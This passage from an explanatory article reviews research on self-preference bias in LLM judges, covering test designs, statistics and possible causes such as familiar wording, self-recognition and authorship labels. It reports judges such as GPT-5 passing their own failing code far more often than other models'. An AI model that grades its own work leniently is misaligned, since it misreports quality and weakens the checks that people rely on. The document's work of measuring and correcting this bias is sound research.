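Even authors with peer review experience predicted acceptance poorly. The researchers scored each estimate by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors the conference had invited to review papers averaged 0.36, and those it had invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33. Answering 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

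However, predicting acceptance is different from judging quality, and the survey question included a note that an author's estimate might not match their opinion of the paper. An author could judge a paper's quality accurately and still overestimate its chance of acceptance. Some authors may also have exaggerated their estimates in case their answers leaked. The survey received only about 27% of the possible responses.

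Authors who had submitted several papers also ranked them by scientific contribution. When an author ranked one paper above another and gave the two different chances of acceptance, the higher-ranked paper had the higher chance in 93% of cases. In the other 7%, the author expected reviewers to prefer the lower-ranked paper. The predictions therefore partly reflect authors' own opinions of their papers, but a ranking cannot show whether an author overrates all of them.

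Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Gardner and colleagues that directly compared authors' and reviewers' quality ratings. At an Australasian engineering education conference, 75% of authors rated their own paper above the average of its reviewers' ratings. If authors and reviewers had used the same standard, the figure should have been close to half. But only 60 authors responded over two years, and the reviewers may have been too harsh.

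How far authors overrate their papers is hard to measure, because even people who know a paper well disagree about how good it is. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of their joint papers, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. When the conference had accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author disagreed with those decisions 34% of the time. These disagreements complicate proposals to use authors' rankings to correct review scores. The IKEA effect would lead co-authors to favour the papers they had worked on most, but the survey did not record who had done what.

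### Causes that could also affect a model

Even if a judge model feels no effort or pride and has no sense of possession, it could still overrate its own work for other reasons:

- It may believe that the work is its own, rightly or wrongly, and raise its rating as Koster's participants did.
- The work may suit its taste, much as reviewers may favour papers from their own school of thought.
- The wording may be familiar. Pelled cites research in which people were more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to read, and a model may respond similarly to text that resembles what it would write.
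- It may misunderstand the same things when judging as it did when writing, and so miss its own mistakes.

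## How to test whether a judge model favours its own output

A test for self-preference has to rule out the other explanations from the first section: better answers, general leniency and poor judgement on hard questions. On tasks with known answers, an evaluator can do this in five steps.

### The five steps, with an example

First, the evaluator gives the same tasks to the judge model and several other models. Some of the other models should be about as capable as the judge, since strong models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. The evaluator can include models from the judge's family but should report their results separately, because the judge may favour them too.

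Second, the evaluator obtains ground truth for every answer, for example by running each program against a set of tests.

Third, the judge marks every item, and the evaluator counts its undeserved passes. An item is one criterion or test applied to one answer. Only items that an answer really fails matter here, because a judge cannot be too generous about an item that deserves to pass. For a judge *J* and a generator *G*, the rate of undeserved passes is

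$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{failed items of } G \text{ that } J \text{ passes}}{\text{all failed items of } G}$$

Suppose a judge model gets 200 items wrong and, when grading its own answers, passes 36 of those wrong ones, or 18%. It passes 10%, 12% and 14% of the wrong answers from three unrelated models.

Fourth, the evaluator compares the judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards the unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues do this by dividing one by the average of the others:

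$$\text{ratio} = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated } G} = \frac{0.18}{(0.10+0.12+0.14)/3} = 1.5$$

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. This judge is 50% more likely to pass a failed item if the answer is its own. However, the 18% comes from a small sample (36 out of 200), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 23%. Even if the 12% were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9. With only 50 failed items, the range would be 0.6 to 2.4, which includes 1, so the test would not show whether the judge favours its own answers.

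The last step controls for difficulty, because the judge's own wrong answers are mostly to questions it finds hard. The evaluator finds questions that the judge and another model both answered wrongly and a third model answered correctly. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the correct one, then does the same with the other model's wrong answer. Suppose it votes for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 0.40 and for the other model's with a probability of 0.36. Most of its votes for itself then reflect poor judgement on hard questions, and the difference of 4 percentage points is due to self-preference.

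Whether 4 points could be chance depends on how many questions there are and how much the difference varies between them. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, then 400 questions give

$$t = \frac{0.04}{0.30/\sqrt{400}} \approx 2.7$$

which is well above the threshold of about 1.65 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 25 questions, *t* would be only 0.7.

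### Undeserved passes in code, instructions and medical advice

Pombal and colleagues calculated the ratio for twelve judge models from 2025 or earlier, which also generated the outputs being judged. They used two benchmarks with ground truth. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench asks for computer programs, and the researchers treated each of 5,685 tests as a criterion that the judge had to mark as met or not met without running the code.

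On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The ratio also has a ceiling that can hide a bias. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, passed 96% of the items that unrelated models had failed. Even if it had passed all its own failures, its ratio would have been only 1/0.96, or 1.04. A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the judge catches a fair share of other models' mistakes.

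The results for code were clearer, with eight of the twelve judges significantly above 1. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Overall accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
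| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of their own failures, but GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. Its ratio of own-failure pass rate to other-failure pass rate is therefore about twelve times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5's. Measuring how far a judge inflates its own score requires both rates as well as the ratio.

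Pombal and colleagues tested judges on medical advice using HealthBench. Because HealthBench has no ground truth, they used a majority vote of five judge models, one from each family, in its place. Six judges graded their own output significantly more leniently than this vote would justify. GPT-5 was the most lenient, with a ratio of 1.54. Four judges, including both Llama models, graded their own output significantly more harshly than the vote would justify.

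The vote that stood in for ground truth probably hid some of the bias, because the voters included each judge or another model from its family. When the researchers left each judge's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67, and the ratio for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from 1.00 to 1.26. Most other ratios barely changed. An evaluator who relies on a vote should therefore exclude the judge's family from it.

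The choice of comparison models also matters because it can move a judge's ratio from one side of 1 to the other. When Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with unrelated models whose medical answers were of similar quality, Qwen 3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.90 to 1.13.

To see how the bias affects a ranking, the researchers compared the HealthBench score each judge gave a generator with the score from the majority vote. They then subtracted each judge's average difference across all generators to remove its general strictness or leniency. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points, Gemma 3 4B by 10.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear shift.

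Self-preference may not explain all of the figure for Gemma 3 4B. It is the least accurate of the twelve judges on HealthBench, and a judge that often misjudges answers tends to give weak and strong generators similar scores. That would raise Gemma 3 4B's own low score and reduce GPT-5's high one, which it marked down by 12.5 points. But Gemma 3 4B raised the two Llama models' scores, which were even lower than its own, by less than 2 points each, so inaccuracy cannot explain the whole rise in its own score.

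The bias varied with the type of criterion. Criteria about communication increased the odds of an undeserved pass about 6.5 times as much for a judge's own answers as for other models' answers, though the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. For criteria about emergency referrals, the figure was about 2.2. Negative criteria increased self-preference slightly. When the researchers pooled all twelve judges, they found no overall self-preference, because some judges favoured their own answers and others were harder on them, and the two effects cancelled out. An evaluator therefore has to test the particular judge they plan to use.

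Self-preference also depends on the format of the evaluation. On IFEval, it was clearly strongest in pairwise comparison, and about equally mild when judges gave a numeric score or marked a rubric. Pombal and colleagues suggest that seeing its own answer next to a rival's makes it easier for a judge to recognise and favour it. To save money, they compared the formats only on open-weight models, so this result does not cover GPT-5 or the Claude models.

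### How GPT-5 can be 97% accurate and still favour itself

GPT-5's own code passed about 94% of the tests, so GPT-5 had only 337 of its own failures to judge. It wrongly marked 128 of them as passes. Its 97% accuracy covers roughly 68,000 verdicts on code from all twelve generators. Its own failures make up about 0.5% of these, so it could have marked every one as a pass and still been about 97% accurate.

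Those 128 undeserved passes could still change a ranking. They add about 2.3 percentage points to GPT-5's score, before subtracting points for any correct code that it wrongly failed. For an unrelated rival that fails 15% of the tests, a 1.9% rate of undeserved passes adds only 0.3 points.

The 20-fold ratio is probably too high as a measure of self-preference, because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to detect. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the judges marked with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. Within these groups, GPT-5's ratio was mostly between 7 and 15. GPT-5 had too few failures for a reliable estimate in the groups that were easier to mark.

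They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8) and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B (6.5 to 39.0). This comparison is close to the fifth step of the procedure, and it still shows a large bias. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5's bug may be harder to spot, so the ratio could still partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

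GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass failures by gpt-oss-120b as failures by unrelated models. gpt-oss-120b favoured GPT-5's failures by a factor of 9 and its own by a factor of 6. A specific preference for its own work cannot explain that result. The two models may share blind spots, or GPT-5's mistakes may be the hardest to find. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of bias towards a model's family, separates that bias from a preference for the judge's own output by never having judges score their own output. Any remaining preference can then be attributed to the family or to something its members have in common.

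### Strong judges are mostly right about themselves

Chen and colleagues studied pairwise comparison, where a judge can often favour its own answers and still be right most of the time. Each of their eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and a set of programming exercises (MBPP+). The researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers.

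They then calculated two percentages from the questions on which exactly one answer was correct:

$$\text{deserved share} = \frac{\text{votes for itself when it is correct}}{\text{all votes for itself}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{votes for itself when it is wrong}}{\text{questions on which it is wrong}}$$

The two percentages have different denominators, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. The judge in the first section's example voted for itself on 78 of the 80 questions it answered correctly and 10 of the 20 it answered wrongly. Its deserved share is 78/88, or 89%, and its harmful rate is 10/20, or 50%.

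Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge on MATH500, is a more extreme case. About 97% of its votes for itself were deserved, but when it was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose itself 86% of the time. On MMLU, this harmful rate was 73%. In general, stronger models had both a higher deserved share and a higher harmful rate, though the pattern for harmful votes was weaker in programming. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are more confident in their own answers, even when they are wrong.

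The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an average of seven percentages, one for each opponent, all weighted equally. Some of these are probably based on only a few problems, because weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong. The harmful rate was exactly 100% against five opponents, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, two of the stronger ones.

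The harmful rate also includes no comparison with other models' wrong answers, so these results show that a strong judge is unreliable on the questions it gets wrong, but not that it favours itself.

### What remains after matching wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues made that comparison by repeating four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, on 37,448 comparisons. For each question a judge had got wrong, they found other models that had also lost to the same opponent. They measured the probability the judge gave to each possible vote, not just its final choice, and averaged this over both orders. If several models had a matching wrong answer, the researchers averaged over those too.

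In the table, the excess is the difference between the judge's votes for its own wrong answers and its votes for the matched ones.

| Judge and test | Votes for own wrong answers | Votes for others' matched wrong answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
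| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |

A judge that is only guessing can look seriously biased towards itself. When its own answer was the worse of two, the smallest Qwen model still chose it half the time, but it chose other models' worse answers just as often, so it seems to have been guessing. Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured its own answers on factual questions but not at all on mathematics, so a judge that passes the test on one kind of task may fail it on another.

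Roytburg and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of 89.6%, the figure they use to summarise their results. In the official conference abstract, they say the results that remained significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference, which would mean that most of it is real. In the paper's introduction, they say the judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of it, so most of it would not be real self-preference.

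The results table supports the introduction. For each experiment (one judge on one test), it gives the percentage by which the judge's votes for its own wrong answers shrink after subtracting its votes for the matched answers. In the worked example, they shrink from 40 to 4 points, or by 90%. The average reduction across 50 experiments is about 89.5%, leaving out four on news summaries. Some reductions are greater than 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Counting these as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which would not change the conclusion much.

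The 89.6% figure is therefore a reduction in measured bias, not the share of judges or experiments that were free of self-preference. A significant excess remained in 28 of the 54 experiments, which seems to be the source of the 51% in the abstract. A large percentage reduction can also leave a bias that matters. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40% of the time, the measured bias falls by 80%, from 50 points to 10, but those 10 points could easily decide a close ranking.

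This control works best when the matched answers are equally bad. Two models can both lose to the same opponent even if one made a small mistake and the other wrote nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and their matched models had similar overall success rates, which suggests that such differences mostly average out. Removing matched models from the judge's own family also made little difference.

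A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it still believes that answer. If it chose option B, a matched model that chose C would be a poor comparison. In a check on the mathematics, knowledge and programming tests, the researchers therefore used only matched models that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Three large models still favoured themselves on average: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight judges showed no excess. Agreement with the final answer therefore does not seem to fully explain why those three favoured themselves.

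The evidence has other limitations. Some samples are tiny. The 20-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, for example, comes from 20 wrong answers. On open-ended tasks such as translation, other models decided which answer was worse, so their errors could look like bias in the judge. The judges are also several generations old.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Several of the apparent contradictions come from differences in how researchers measured the bias. For Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own wrong answers on MATH500, Chen and colleagues report 86% and Roytburg and colleagues report 54% before applying their control. The first figure counts final verdicts and weights every opponent equally, while the second averages probabilities and seems to give more weight to opponents with more usable questions. The 20-point excess instead measures how far the votes for the judge's own wrong answers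 exceed those that other models' wrong answers receive.

To compare GPT-5's 20-fold ratio with the finding that most self-preference disappears, we can calculate a ratio of votes from the matched-answer results too. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU it is 62.0/42.7, or about 1.5, far below GPT-5's 5.5 to 12.3 on tests that both models had failed. Much of this gap may come from the denominator, which is the rate for other models. GPT-5 catches nearly all of their mistakes in code, while Qwen2.5-72B votes for 43% of their wrong answers, so its ratio cannot be high. The studies also used different models and formats, so they can't show whether GPT-5 is more biased.

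The studies also differ on whether a judge becomes less biased if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that it does, with Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on MATH500 falling from 57% to 19%. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after subtracting votes for matched answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the excess was 9 points without reasoning and 19 points with it, though the 9-point figure comes from only 29 wrong answers. On MMLU, its excess fell from 10 points to −5 with reasoning.

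Both findings can be true. Reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers in general without making it fairer to other models. For example, if reasoning cuts votes for the judge's own wrong answers from 40% to 20% and votes for other models' wrong answers from 36% to 10%, the harmful rate halves but the excess grows from 4 points to 10. Something similar may have happened on IFEval, where Pombal and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned. Its accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at the highest, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio showed no clear trend.

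Other differences are probably real. In one study, the Llama models graded their own output harshly in medical advice but leniently in code. The study used the same measure for both, so the choice of method doesn't explain the difference.

### When there is no ground truth

Evaluators without an answer key can still hold the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does this with rankings of medical answers:

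$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's bias is +1. The quality of the answer cancels out because all the judges rank the same text. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes a similar comparison with scores, and adds a regression to account for some judges being stricter than others.

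This approach shows that a judge rates its own answer more highly than others do, but not whose rating is right. The judge may have noticed a strength that the others missed, or the others may share a dislike of its style. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues object that *Play Favorites* cannot separate harmful from legitimate self-preference.

It is still much better than comparing the scores a judge gives its own work with those it gives other models' work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) made this comparison for ten more recent judges, and the results varied widely. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Two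 of the judges also gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings. Scores that barely distinguish between answers give little evidence of which models a judge favours, so an evaluator should check the spread of a judge's scores before testing it for bias.

### How these controls compare with those for people

Studies of citation bias in human reviewers by Stelmakh and colleagues and by Barnett also held the work fixed and changed the judge. The drawback is that reviewers differ in other ways, such as expertise.

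An evaluator can test a judge model by holding the judge fixed and changing the author. The same model can grade thousands of answers by itself and others, so its strictness cancels out and the evaluator doesn't need a second judge with similar expertise. Peer review rarely allows this comparison, because a conference reviewer sees only a few papers and normally none of their own. However, the judge's wrong answers may be easier or harder to spot than other models' wrong answers. Matching wrong answers on how easy they are to spot controls for this difference, as matching reviewers on expertise does in peer review.

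The biggest advantage of testing judge models is that an evaluator can compare their scores with ground truth. Peer review has no answer key that shows whether a paper deserved acceptance. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), which asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers, illustrates the difficulty. In matched pairs of reviews, authors rated those that recommended acceptance about 1.4 points higher, on a 7-point scale, than those that recommended rejection. The authors had nothing to gain from these ratings, so the researchers attribute the gap to bias, but some of it could be deserved if the favourable reviewers had understood the paper better. With a judge model and an answer key, an evaluator could check whether the higher scores were deserved.

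## Why a judge model favours its own output

The tests in the previous section measure how much a judge favours its own output, but they do not explain why. Researchers have mainly considered four causes: the judge may prefer familiar text, recognise the text as its own, respond to a label that names it as the author, or be more lenient when the work appears in one of its own earlier turns in a conversation.

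In a typical benchmark, the judge sees each answer in a new conversation and under a neutral label, so neither an authorship label nor an earlier turn can explain why GPT-5 passed so much of its own faulty code. Possible explanations are familiarity, recognition, or a blind spot that affects the model both when it writes and when it judges. Labels and earlier turns matter mostly when a model reviews its own work the way coding agents do.

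### Familiar wording

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of *N* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Models write by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

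Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that this explains self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Eight models judged the same pairs, and the researchers measured each model's bias by comparing its choices with people's:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks its own} \mid \text{person did too}) - P(\text{judge picks the other} \mid \text{person did too})$$

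GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's, a difference of 52 percentage points. This difference probably overstates its self-preference, because people chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and the other 12% may include many close calls that any judge could get wrong.

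To test their explanation, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They compared the models' preferences with people's because low-perplexity answers might be better, in which case people should prefer them just as strongly. The researchers could calculate perplexity for six of the eight models, and four of those six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The preference in these four was much the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. This suggests that self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for predictable text.

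The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge. They found the same preference for low perplexity in several Llama models, but could not check those models for self-preference because they had no human ratings of the models' own answers. Perplexity may also be a proxy for something else, such as a conventional chatbot style. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began with a note that it could not see physical objects, while the user preferred GPT-3.5's plain list. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favour answers that follow the policies it has learned. That would make the bias more a matter of GPT-4's particular standard than of familiar wording.

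Later studies suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues took outputs graded by nine open-weight judges and sorted them into four groups by how predictable they were, measured by perplexity. In the most predictable group of code, judges were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failures as other models' failures (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). Familiarity alone should produce no such gap between outputs that are about equally predictable. However, a judge's own code may still have been more predictable than the other code in that group, so this does not rule out familiarity as the whole cause. The ratio was only 1.03 in the most predictable group of medical answers, and there was no clear self-preference for instruction-following. The results for less predictable code are too uncertain to be useful, with an interval of 0 to 44 in one group.

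*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined how closely a judge's choices follow perplexity when it compares answers in different languages. The correlations were only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity differences accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers when the perplexity difference was held constant. This study was about language rather than self-preference, but it shows that a judge can have a strong preference that perplexity does not explain.

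A taste for familiar text may also extend to text from other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. To find out whether models also preferred their own writing to that of other models, Żatuchin calculated

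$$\text{own-model premium} = \text{average share for own text} - \text{average share for other models' text}$$

where each share is how often a model chose the model-written description. Because all five models both wrote and chose, differences in writing quality and in general fondness for model-written text cancel out. The premium was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

The study would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The result therefore fits the idea that models share a preference for text like their own, though Żatuchin did not measure perplexity. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

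People can also prefer what is familiar, as the grant evaluators did when they gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. If familiarity is an important cause of self-preference in models, rewriting answers in a common style should reduce it, but hiding the author's name should not. A judge may also find another model's text familiar because that model was trained on the judge's output, which is one way preference leakage could arise.

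### Recognising its own text

A judge might instead recognise a text as its own and favour it for that reason. This idea comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. The researchers showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When shown one summary at a time, it rarely identified any as its own, including those it had written.

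The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both became more than 90% accurate. The better a model was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly a straight line. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing lengths, fell along the same line. The researchers also checked that the trained models had not started writing better summaries.

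This does not prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. The two questions had the same format, and a model could answer both by picking the summary it judges better. Its scores for recognition and preference would then rise together even if it could not recognise its own writing.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this habit. The researchers asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them recognise themselves, much like a bank's security questions. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. After the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

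No model could consistently recognise its own answers. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers, while stronger models picked their own. Claude 3 Opus, for example, chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. On some questions, a model identified its own answer more than 90% of the time, often because the answer had an unusual opening or layout, or was a refusal. Models may therefore be able to recognise their own answers in particular cases but not in general.

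Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on essays, stories and technical explanations. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% accuracy for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500 words. Answering "no" every time would have scored 90%. When asked to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

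Their guesses were far from random, though. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, models often associated good writing with these well-known families. GPT-5 once did not claim a text because it was uncertain, and another time treated "gpt-5" as a fake name because it had no information that the model had been released.

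Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference. But their questions test whether a model can report that it wrote something. A model might fail that test because its developers trained it not to make such claims, or because it responds to features of its own writing without being able to name the author.

A result from Pombal and colleagues at first seems to support the idea that judges favour their own output because they recognise it. The study asked each of the nine open-weight judges whether it had written each of its own outputs. On code, when judges recognised an output as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass their own failures as unrelated models' failures. When they did not recognise it, the ratio was 0.72, so they were harder on their own failures than on those of other models. The difference was smaller for medical answers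 (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still for instruction-following (1.16 and 1.09).

But if models tend to claim as their own whatever they think is good, they would be more likely both to claim and to pass the failed programs that looked correct to them. Recognition and leniency would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. To separate them, researchers could check whether a judge is equally lenient towards other models' failures that it wrongly claims as its own.

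A judge model that mistakes another model's text for its own could favour that text, much as Koster's participants overvalued shoes they wrongly believed they had made. In most tests, this would look like an error rather than self-preference.

### Authorship labels

Koster and colleagues used true and false labels to test whether believing you made something is enough to make you value it more. Chae and colleagues, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran a similar test on ten models from 2025 and 2026. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as an event or a character trait, instead of writing anything. Each model did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

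The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the apparent self-preference in scores without labels disappeared after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness. They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation. However, the individual sentences were the same for every model, so the experiment tests whether judges prefer familiar choices, not familiar wording.

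The finding of no self-preference is also less certain than it sounds. In the first analysis, which included all ten judges, they scored their own selections 0.18 points too high on average. This effect disappeared when the researchers excluded the two judges whose scores barely varied. When they kept all ten but allowed the effect to differ between judges, the average was still 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The judges may therefore have a modest bias on average, and some may be clearly biased in either direction.

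For the labelled test, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost equally when it did not know their source. They labelled each one "your own selection" or said it came from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the selection's real source made no detectable difference. The label's effect ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how well the ingredients depended on and deepened each other.

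All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, but for different reasons. The table compares the judges' scores under each label with their scores without labels.

| Judge | Change when labelled its own | Change when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
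| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Average of all ten judges | +0.15 | −0.28 |

About two-thirds of the average effect therefore came from lower scores for work labelled as another model's, rather than higher scores for work labelled as the judge's own, which makes the parallel with the IKEA effect less exact. Some judges may have treated "another language model" as a sign of lower quality. The study did not include a label such as "a professional writer", which would have helped to test this.

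The effect was smaller for more realistic material. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, which a different model rewrote in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24 compared with the "other" label, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A judge told that a proposal is its own may therefore rate it as more original but less feasible, which does not fit a general preference for its own work.

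Earlier evidence on the effect of labels was mixed. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of news summaries from two sets of articles. On one set, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own, even though another source had written it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for those models on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

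A later test used model names instead of the words "your own". Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, had four models judge plans for spending a limited cybersecurity budget. They swapped the names on the plans so that, for example, the Claude judge saw a plan by ChatGPT under the name "Claude". They compared each score with the one the same judge had given that plan when it was unnamed, in 27 cases per judge. On a six-step scale, the average change was +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.19 for Grok, −0.26 for Gemini, and zero across all four judges.

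This result conflicts less with that of Chae and colleagues than it seems to. Malacaria and Zhang compared a judge's own name with no name, so the relevant figure from the story experiment is the average change of +0.15, not the 0.43 difference between the two labels. A test with 108 comparisons could easily miss an effect that small. Their test also put names on all four plans at once, so the other three models' names may have affected a judge's scores.

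When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan as "optimal", the judges' average score for it rose by 1.68 points. A label that makes a direct claim about quality can therefore affect scores much more than one that only names the author.

### The model's own earlier turn

An evaluator can paste code into the user's turn of a chat and ask the model to rate it, or can ask the model to rate code that appears in its own previous turn. The code is the same, but its position in the second case implies that the model wrote it. Khullar and colleagues call the resulting leniency self-attribution bias.

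They tested it with SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests that check the solutions. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so there would be enough plausible but wrong code to judge. The models wrote patches, or proposed code changes, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. They gave these ratings in a new conversation, in the turn after they wrote the patch, and in the same response as the patch.

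The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from those that failed. Their measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), can be read as a probability. If one picks a passing and a failing patch at random, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{passing patch has the higher rating}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{the ratings are equal})$$

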